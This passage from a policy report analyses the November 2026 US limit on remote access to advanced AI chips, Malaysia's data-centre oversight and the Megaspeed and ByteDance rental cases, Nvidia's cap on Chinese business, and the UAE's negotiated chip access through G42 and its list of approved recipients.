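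*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 31 May, also points the other way. It describes the 2023 requirement as covering exports "to" restricted companies, including their offices in other countries. This wording is weak evidence on its own, because BIS was answering a different question. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for some chips to another section, and exporters wanted to know whether it still applied after BIS decided not to enforce that rule. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026) reports that BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips, as long as they otherwise complied with the regulations.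 An operator with a Chinese majority tenant could reasonably have found that reassuring.

BIS had already addressed remote access in January 2026, when it set conditions for licences to sell certain chips to China. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, required the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. They show that BIS could restrict remote use through a licence condition, but not that companies needed a licence whenever a remote user passed 50 per cent.

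Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past data centres contestable, but the evidence supports a stronger criticism. The claim about indirect purchases is plausible, but the one about majority tenants reads more like a new rule than an explanation of an old one. Companies still have to take it seriously. An operator that reports itself admits to a violation that a court might not recognise, but staying silent risks a heavier penalty if BIS turns out to be right. Nvidia used the same threshold, half of a customer's chips, in its warning to buyers in November.

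### Reactions and early effects

China objected immediately. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). President Trump left for Asia the day the rule's text appeared and met President Xi three days later. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China did not mention chips in its account of the meeting, though Trump suggested in an interview that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years.

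The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China should avoid reimposing its controls on rare earths, because that would destroy its trade truce with the US. She also thought divisions within the US administration gave Beijing a reason to stay on good terms with Trump.

The economist Haishi Li expects higher costs under the rule to slow innovation at Chinese AI companies, while Chinese chipmakers gain the whole domestic market (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that domestic manufacturers cannot meet demand, although this could start to change in 2027. These forecasts date from the week of the announcement, and evidence of how much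 computing Chinese companies actually lose will take longer, partly because existing services can continue until February.

Katten advise anyone who owns, finances or supplies a foreign data centre to review its customers for restricted ownership, even in an allied country. BIS may amend the rule after the comment period, which could happen before many of these reviews are complete. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also note that Trump has spoken about possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, without making clear what they would be. Jones Day and Holland & Knight were still describing the rule in its original form on 1 December.

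## Malaysia: a host country between US rules and Chinese customers

Malaysian data centres serve both American and Chinese technology companies, and Malaysian law does not require them to tell the government who uses their chips. This became an urgent problem when the US rule of November 2026 gave Malaysian operators with large Chinese customers until 17 February 2027 to obtain US licences. In late November, the Malaysian government did not know which operators had such customers.

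### The growth of Johor

Much of the growth has been in Johor, the southern state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of the electricity they used, and Johor had cheap land and labour. In January 2025 Johor had 22 data centres in operation, eight under construction and more than 30 planned, according to InfoCom's *Οι τεχνολογικοί κολοσσοί θα πληρώνουν περισσότερο για ενέργεια στη Μαλαισία* (2025). Brian Tan, a specialist in technology investment, thought the state could hold up to 40 if it raised its power capacity to 2.7 gigawatts by 2027, fewer than the total of more than 60 already operating, under construction or planned.

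Later figures cover the whole country, and they vary widely because they measure different things. The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. This must be what the sites could draw if developers finished all of them, because only 55 are operating and the energy ministry expects the entire country to need 22,500 megawatts in 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*, the ministry expects data centres to account for 11 per cent of demand that year, which would be about 2,500 megawatts.

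Current capacity is smaller still, at 1,400 megawatts, according to industry sources in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, who estimated that about half of it served the Chinese market. That half may not contain half of the AI chips, since some Malaysian sites run ordinary social media and e-commerce services. The government cannot check the estimate. Johari's ministry had no details from operators about their Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

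The owners include American cloud companies, Malaysian conglomerates and young companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Microsoft and Google are the main sources of new AI capacity, according to Lee's *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (2026). YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, runs colocation sites in Johor, where tenants can install their own servers. Aolani, a chip-rental company founded in Singapore, committed to about 80 megawatts in Malaysia in 2026 and plans to have as much as 580 by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

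### ByteDance and INF Tech

Press reports about Chinese companies and Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia often confuse rental with diversion. US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips there until 19 November 2026, although BIS now claims that some rentals needed a licence earlier. Diversion means moving the hardware itself to a country or buyer that would need a licence to receive it, and doing this without a licence was already illegal.

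Renting was common well before the US restricted it. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, describes Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, typically in leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. Such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

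ByteDance's largest reported rental in Malaysia is with the cloud operator Aolani. The Wall Street Journal reported that Aolani would install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for ByteDance at a cost of around $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* adds that Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025 and owned only about $100 million worth of hardware. Nvidia said ByteDance could legally use the cluster if Aolani built it in compliance with export controls. Aolani told Reuters that it complied fully and aimed to serve many companies in Asia and elsewhere, according to Liberal.gr's *Η ByteDance αποκτά πρόσβαση στα κορυφαία τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης της Nvidia*.

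The figures for the cluster's size and cost come from unnamed people who knew about the deal, and it is unclear how much of the cluster Aolani has installed. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that bankers began reconsidering whether to finance the chips after the US rule appeared. Aolani said it was working to remain compliant.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented on a smaller scale in Indonesia. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* summarises another Wall Street Journal investigation. Aivres, a Californian server maker, sold 32 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million, after helping it to secure INF as a customer. A Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, Inspur, owns a third of Aivres' parent. (Aivres was also due to supply the ByteDance cluster.)

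According to PC Gamer's summary, the servers went to China. This is probably a mistake, because shipping them there would have required a US licence, and export lawyers told the Journal the arrangement complied with the rules. INF says it does no military research and follows US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said all foreign customers, whether American or Chinese, go through the same checks.

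Both rentals would be far above the limit in the November rule. Using the earlier figure of 36,000 TPP for a B200, they compare with the limit of 12,000,000 as follows:

| Rental | Chips | Approximate aggregate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance in Malaysia, planned | 36,000 | 1,296,000,000 | 108 |
| ByteDance in Indonesia, under consideration | 7,000 | 252,000,000 | 21 |
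| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 | 82,800,000 | 7 |

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose troubles preceded the US rule, faces allegations of both rental and diversion. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Since 2024, US authorities have been investigating whether it diverted chips to China.

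On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist. The six include Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. The Department cited a "significant risk" that companies in the group were involved in diverting hardware. It can list a company on that basis without proving diversion in court.

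The link with Alibaba is well documented. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Apex financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its IT equipment and intellectual property as collateral. In CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, an unnamed source says Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in the region. The source adds that such prepayments are common. The collateral makes the arrangement harder to classify, because a Chinese lender that seized the servers would possess the chips rather than rent them.

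The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. YTL called reports that its sites had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said it provided only space, power, cooling and connectivity. Both accounts could be true, because Speedmatrix could have let Alibaba use the chips remotely without anyone moving them. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips and that it will contest the listing. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Huang left in August 2025.

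The best evidence of diversion comes from Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report, describes loan documents in which a Chinese company offered a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as collateral. The rack was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a warranty database and traced the rack to a Taiwanese manufacturer, which would not name the original buyer. Nvidia has never been allowed to ship these chips to China without a US licence, so somebody probably broke the law, though the documents do not show that it was Megaspeed.

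### The chips on China Telecom's network

In October 2026 the Israeli security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring software that their owners had left open to the internet. The chips' internet addresses appeared to be in China, and The Information linked them to China Telecom, a state-owned company. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* treats this as smuggling. However, Lava warns in The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) that a proxy could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China, and that its finding does not establish a violation.

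If the chips were in Malaysia and China Telecom used them over a network, this would be a rental, and their aggregate TPP of 1,728,000 would be well below the November limit. If they were in China, somebody had either diverted them or obtained a licence, and it is not possible to tell which from the network data.

Nvidia did not deny the finding but dismissed smuggling as a "nonfactor", saying that recent court cases involved less than 0.5 per cent of its controlled products. Court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have discovered, so the true share could be higher even if Nvidia's figure is correct.

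### A permit for chips that leave

Malaysia's first measure deals with diversion. On 14 July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring a permit for the export, transhipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) bases the requirement on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. That section requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving an item that is not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods if they know or have reason to suspect that someone will misuse it.

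The announcement applies to all such exports, whereas section 12 depends on what the exporter knows or suspects. An exporter might try to exploit this difference by claiming to have suspected nothing. Adding the chips to the strategic list would probably remove the problem. The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025) reports that the ministry was considering this at the time.

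The government should learn from permit applications where exported chips go, but not who uses the chips that stay in Malaysia. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, so it also lacks a reliable count of arrivals to compare with departures. According to Johari, some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. A company willing to re-export chips secretly is unlikely to apply for a permit, so the government needs to notice that the chips are missing.

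### Declaring chips and electricity

On 12 November 2026 Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose how many AI chips they import, how much electricity they use, and which operators and large cloud companies are behind each site. The government plans to put this requirement into law, and the Digital Ministry expects to present a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. Operators will therefore have to meet the American deadline in February before the Malaysian law is in place.

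The duty would cover only chips subject to US export controls, so the operator of a data centre full of Huawei's chips would have none to declare. This narrow scope fits Malaysia's immediate purpose of showing Washington that restricted chips have not disappeared, but it would give the government an incomplete picture of the AI computing on its territory.

Electricity records could reveal some false declarations. A site that reported 10,000 H100s but drew one megawatt would need to explain the gap, since the chips alone could draw seven. But inspectors could not calculate the number of chips from electricity use, because 2,000 H100s at half their maximum power use as much as 1,000 at full power. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) relays a judgement that such a count is "virtually impossible". Serial numbers and site visits would be better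 evidence, but Johari did not say whether the law would require either.

Neither figure identifies a customer. Johari told a Malaysian newspaper that the ministry would collect customer information "on an ongoing basis" under the new duty, but did not specify how far down the chain of customers it would ask. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, points out that confidentiality agreements bind most operators and that colocation companies may not know who ultimately uses the servers. He wants a secure reporting system so that the authorities can identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

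In the example of the four customers in Johor, the operator's declaration would show at least 1,700 H100s. If the operator also had to list its direct customers, the government would see the subsidiary and could trace it to its parent company in Beijing. The government would still need to ask the reseller and the start-up about their clients.

### Power, water and permission to build

Malaysia has more control over a data centre before it opens than afterwards. The environment minister said in January 2025 that the government was becoming "more selective" about projects and favoured those using advanced technology. He also told companies to expect higher charges for electricity and water. An application can include details of who will own and run a site, and under Johari's proposal it would also include the number of chips. But an operator may sign up most of its tenants after approval, and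 replace them later.

The government will also make operators pay for electricity capacity that they reserve but do not use. This discourages companies from reserving power for sites they may never fill. It also raises the cost of complying with the US rule, because an operator that ends a Chinese company's contract will have to pay for the idle capacity until it finds another tenant. Malaysia has separately announced a wholesale electricity market for large users, to protect supplies for households and factories.

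The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), which promotes and approves investment, is in contact with every operator. After the Entity List decision, the government had MIDA advise operators not to host or serve the seven blacklisted companies. *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reports that the data-centre company DayOne had ended its dealings with Speedmatrix by 3 December. MIDA could act quickly because the US government had already named the companies. It could not send a similar notice about restricted tenants in general because it does not know who they are.

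### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing five people with knowledge of the matter, that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report to the news agency AFP (Yeni Şafak, *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*). Reuters could not immediately verify it (The Standard, *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*), and Nvidia had apparently issued nothing in writing.

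The limit is probably real, though its exact terms are uncertain. CNBC's report of Nvidia's warning to buyers describes a similar threshold, and the Straits Times article on chip smuggling presents the condition as an existing requirement for Malaysian partners. But the AFP account describes the limit as a share of services, whereas TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* describes it as a share of revenue. An operator that charged its Chinese customers more than others could stay within the limit on services but exceed the one on revenue. The reports agree that the condition applies only to future contracts.

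A term like this can work as regulation because operators need Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia does not have to prove a violation in court or show that it has jurisdiction over a Malaysian company, because it can sell the chips to someone else. The term also covers partners worldwide, and Nvidia can introduce it in a phone call. But partners cannot read the exact wording, comment on a draft or appeal to an independent body, and Nvidia can make exceptions without telling anyone.

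Nvidia's condition limits Chinese customers' share of an operator's business, while the US rule limits the amount of computing they can rent without a licence. Suppose an operator has one site, rents out only H100s and charges everyone the same price. With 1,545 chips, it could rent 757 to Chinese companies under either limit. With 1,000 chips, Nvidia's condition would be stricter and allow only 490. With 100,000 chips, Nvidia's condition would allow 49,000, but the US rule would still require a licence for the 758th.

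For large operators, the US rule has therefore superseded much of Nvidia's condition. The condition still matters if they obtain a licence, or if their Chinese customers use the chips only for recommender systems, which the rule exempts. In either case, they would need enough non-Chinese customers. If ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips counted as a new contract, Aolani would have to rent about 37,500 similar chips to non-Chinese companies. One Singapore provider said it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

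Nvidia has also cut the number of approved Asian buyers by more than half and now requires Southeast Asian companies that want to become cloud partners to use tracking software. These measures may help prevent diversion. The limit on Chinese business does not address diversion directly, since an operator could have mostly Malaysian customers and still ship some of its servers to China.

### China's rules for companies that compute abroad

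Chinese policy gives companies a reason to use foreign data centres but also requires them to do some work in China. The government has told new data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* cites a report by The Information that regulators also barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres. Both measures make foreign data centres more attractive to companies that prefer Nvidia's hardware. But Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so they have to customise models in China when they use a local client's data.

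On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The commerce ministry says the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (explanation reproduced in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). By that test, renting a chip in Johor is not itself an export, but installing a restricted model on it could be. Letting foreigners use such a model online would not count as an export.

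The proposal favours Chinese companies that own their infrastructure abroad. The ministry promises almost immediate approval for technology exports connected with foreign computing centres that these companies build and run, and offers similar treatment for models in a company's own foreign cloud. Its examples do not include rented data centres, so companies that rent may face a slower process. However, the US makes it hard for Chinese companies to fill the centres they own abroad with Nvidia chips.

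Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. They must report the recipient, country, intended use and expected value, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The Chinese government may therefore learn that a Chinese company has taken a model to Malaysia before the Malaysian government does. The AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

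### What Malaysia wants and how it has responded

Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth RM123.5 billion. Builders won a record RM18.2 billion (about $4.4 billion) in data-centre contracts during the year. The United States contributed about RM60 billion of foreign investment, and China and Singapore about RM38 billion each, so the government has good reason not to offend either the United States or China. "Ours is a trading nation," Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said during the Megaspeed affair, adding that Malaysia wanted companies to follow the rules.

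The government's position changed quickly in November. On 10 November Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Two days later he said he could not see what law would apply if a company bought chips for its own use in data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it had not cleared anyone and was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. By 24 November he was referring questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

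Johari's doubt about the law was reasonable. Malaysia's permit rule covers chips that leave the country, and renting to Alibaba is not an export. His government can investigate re-exports under its own law, but it would need a new legal basis to enforce the American limit on rentals. He has told operators that the US rule is already in force, but by late November the ministry had not issued an official notice because it was still seeking clarification from Washington. Cooperation among the foreign investigators has also been poor. Singapore complained that the US gave it little help with its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed.

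The US licence requirement also affects Malaysians' own access to computing. Because it exempts American companies that report their shipments, a hospital that needs more capacity soon may find it easier to rent from an American company in Malaysia than from a Malaysian one. Analysts at the investment bank Kenanga expect demand to remain strong but to favour American customers and operators without Chinese links, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). They point to 12.3 gigawatts of planned capacity that already has an electricity supply. Malaysia could therefore keep most of its investment and still become more dependent on the United States.

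Local companies are more exposed. YTL's power company lost an eighth of its market value, about RM5.5 billion, in the week investors learned of its possible links to Megaspeed. YTL says the US rule does not affect its colocation services. Where tenants own the chips, the rule may not affect YTL's own legal duties, but those tenants could still need licences, and YTL would lose business if they failed to get them.

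Some Chinese tenants are already considering Chinese suppliers. Tencent may move as much as half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to them, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Replacing the rented capacity would be difficult. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that foreign data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they decide how much to move.

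## The United Arab Emirates: oversight by agreement between governments

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has obtained American chips by negotiating with the US government over who may run them and on what terms. The UAE's government and its leading AI company, G42, promised to change suppliers, improve security and invest in the United States in exchange for access. Malaysia, by contrast, had to react to a US rule after its data centres had already signed up Chinese customers. Negotiation can secure commitments that would be hard to write into a general rule, but the public knows most of them only from officials' summaries and press reports.

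### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 is based in Abu Dhabi and controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company used to work with China's Huawei. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle East, where it feared Chinese companies might obtain them through intermediaries. Late that year G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its investments in China, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*.

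Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board as part of the deal, as Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reports. Microsoft (2024) describes an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" behind the investment. The parties to it are the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with both governments. They agreed to improve the security of the infrastructure they share and to comply with US and international laws on trade, security and responsible AI. This implies some screening of customers, because G42 must know who its customers are to obey US restrictions on particular companies. The deal reportedly also included removing Huawei equipment.

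Microsoft calls the agreement binding, but neither company appears to have published the full text, so it is unclear whether either government could enforce it directly or whether a breach would be a matter between the companies. Microsoft has a strong reason to take the agreement seriously because it needs the US government's goodwill for its exports. But Microsoft also profits if G42 grows, so it is a poor substitute for an independent inspector.

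Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called G42's choice of Microsoft over Huawei "generally a positive development", according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. G42 announced its break with Chinese firms before it signed with Microsoft, so the prospect of losing American technology had probably largely caused the break. The agreement made it harder for G42 to resume working with Chinese firms.

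### The campus and what the UAE gave for it

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a much larger project, the UAE-US AI Campus, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts on a 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. It also agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

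G42 leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Press reports from May 2025 described a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Neither the US licences announced that November nor the 2026 rule on the UAE sets such a share, so it is uncertain whether the split still applies.

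Even a fixed split of the chips among recipients would not determine who uses them. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first phase will have enough capacity to connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said the campus could "serve roughly half the world's population", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). If it does, most of its users will live in countries that had no part in the agreement.

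### Licences for G42 and Humain

Microsoft was the first to benefit, receiving licences for its own data centres in the UAE from both the Biden and Trump administrations. On 19 November 2025 the US government approved chip sales to G42 itself and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

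At 54,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 chips come to 1,890,000,000 TPP, as much as about 119,400 of the faster H100s. That is more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have let all the operators without approval in a middle-group country import over three years. (The calculation assumes that the Commerce Department counted each processor as one chip, although Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a unit that contains several.)

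The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. It adds that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that the details were not final when the department announced the approvals. BIS was to monitor compliance.

Humain received the same quantity under the same published conditions, and Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) notes that the announcement coincided with the Saudi crown prince's visit to the United States. The identical allocations and their timing look more like diplomacy than the result of two separate assessments, although the two companies may have had equally good security and an equal need for chips.

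Saudi Arabia has since fallen behind. In July 2026 BIS largely replaced licences with a list of approved recipients, but only for the UAE.

### A list in place of licences

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the new arrangement, which took effect on 10 July. BIS moved the UAE out of two country groups associated with weapons risks and into Country Group A:5, whose members qualify for more exceptions from licensing. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted certain recipients:

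| Recipient in the UAE | Position from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| State-owned companies and government contractors | Not covered by the agencies' exemption |
| G42 and its company Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed, with no expiry date |
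| MGX, a company headquartered in the UAE | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Must obtain a licence or apply to join the list |

The published list does not limit how many chips a company may receive, so G42 can go beyond its 35,000 chips without another licence while the exemption lasts. The list also contains no security standards or duty to report customers. BIS may have agreed such terms privately, and the conditions of the 2025 licences presumably still apply to chips shipped under them. But the published rules impose fewer duties on the UAE's approved companies than the earlier US programme imposed on approved operators. That programme, which BIS abolished for data centres in November 2026, required inspections and half-yearly reports on customers.

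The process for joining the list is also quicker and more political. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which helped assess applicants under the earlier programme, have no stated role. BIS says it will consider each applicant's record and ability to comply.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. By then they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. BIS does not explain what becoming a US company would involve. If setting up an American parent company were enough, Sheikh Tahnoun could remain in control and little would change in practice. If BIS required American ownership, the UAE would have to give up control of the company at the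 centre of its AI plans.

### What the November rule changed

Holland & Knight lists the licence requirement for the UAE as new in the November 2026 rule, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. In practice, the requirement mostly preserves the July position. BIS had been relying on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which it had stopped enforcing against most countries but not against the UAE. When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it needed a separate requirement for the UAE to prevent unlisted Emirati companies from buying chips freely.

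Malaysia's exemption is open to any company headquartered in the United States, whereas the UAE's covers only the named companies. A smaller American cloud company would therefore find it easier to expand in Johor than in Abu Dhabi. However, the UAE's list includes a leading local company, and Malaysia has no equivalent.

Companies on the list are still subject to the new control on remote access. Under the July rule, approval does not override the end-use controls in Part 744 of the export regulations, which include the remote-access control. G42 would need a licence before it rented more than 222 GB300s to restricted companies, which is less than 1 per cent of its 35,000 chips.

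### Which customers may use the chips

Suppose G42 ran the H100 data centre with the four customers. The Beijing company's subsidiary, with 1,000 chips, would exceed the limit by itself, as it did in Johor. But the UAE also promised to cut AI ties with China, which might rule out the subsidiary even if it rented only 100 chips. The promise might also rule out the start-up training a model for a Chinese client. Both exclusions depend on whether "ties" includes tenants as well as suppliers and investors, which is unclear from the public descriptions.

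Chips are exempt only if the recipient and "all end users" are on the approved list. If "end users" included anyone who rents time on a chip, even a private hospital in Abu Dhabi would have to apply to BIS before G42 could serve it with exempt chips. BIS probably doesn't intend this, because it would defeat the purpose of approving cloud companies. Its 2009 opinion supports a narrower reading, because it holds that a cloud customer receives no exported item. However, its more recent guidance treats a change in who uses a chip as a possible transfer, so G42 would be wise to ask BIS.

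A customer from a third country is subject to several countries' laws at once. If a Kenyan bank rents chips from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, for example, the UAE can claim jurisdiction because the data centre is on its territory, and the United States can do so because Microsoft is an American company and the chips fall under US export controls. Kenya can regulate what the bank does with its customers' data. The bank's contract may specify which country's courts settle billing disputes, but it cannot override any government's export or data rules.

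If the bank rented from G42 instead, it would avoid using an American provider, but the United States would still have a claim over the chips. If the United States removed G42 from the list, the bank could lose the chance to expand, and the bank's government would have no part in the negotiations. That is a serious drawback for a campus that aims to serve other countries.

### Deliveries and the war

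Al Otaiba announced in May 2026 that the first batch of chips had arrived and that more would follow in the coming months, according to Ata's *Al Otaiba*. He did not say how many chips. He expected the first 200 megawatts of the campus, 4 per cent of the planned total, to open "very soon". In September, Reuters reported that this capacity was still due by the end of 2026.

By then war had changed the plans for the rest of the project. Iran attacked neighbours that host American forces, and in March its strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April the Iranian armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that purported to show its location. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. G42 said that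 work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review, while OpenAI reported "good progress". The first phase is expected to continue at its original site with better protection.

Dispersal may keep the chips safer from missiles, but it will make them harder to inspect, because inspectors will have to visit many sites instead of counting racks on one campus. Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains, and the UAE may be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into them.

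### Detecting and punishing a breach

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American goods. Al Otaiba says the country has introduced strict and transparent safeguards under joint oversight with the United States. Such checks can show whether chips have gone missing, but only the operator's records show who rents them. Neither government has published rules on how often American officials may see those records.

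The UAE would have to supervise G42, a company controlled by its own national security adviser. That could discourage an honest investigation. But it also makes it harder for the UAE to blame a breach on a rogue firm, because G42's conduct reflects directly on the state.

The United States can penalise breaches of its export rules and refuse further chip exports. It can also change the UAE's list quickly, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the July rule without public comment under an exemption in the export control statute. In the November rule, BIS threatens to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, which would hurt the UAE because it gained a better status only in July. Breaking the investment promises or keeping Chinese AI partners may not violate any export rule, in which case the main remedy would be political.

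### Specific promises and political favour

The best argument for such agreements is that they can address a specific risk. The United States worried about G42's links with China, and G42 agreed to give them up. A general rule could have refused chips to any company with Chinese suppliers, but it would also have denied them to many companies that raised no concern. The continuing need for chips also gives Washington leverage after the signing, especially while a project is only partly built. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals of G42 and Humain as a regulatory precedent for AI cooperation.

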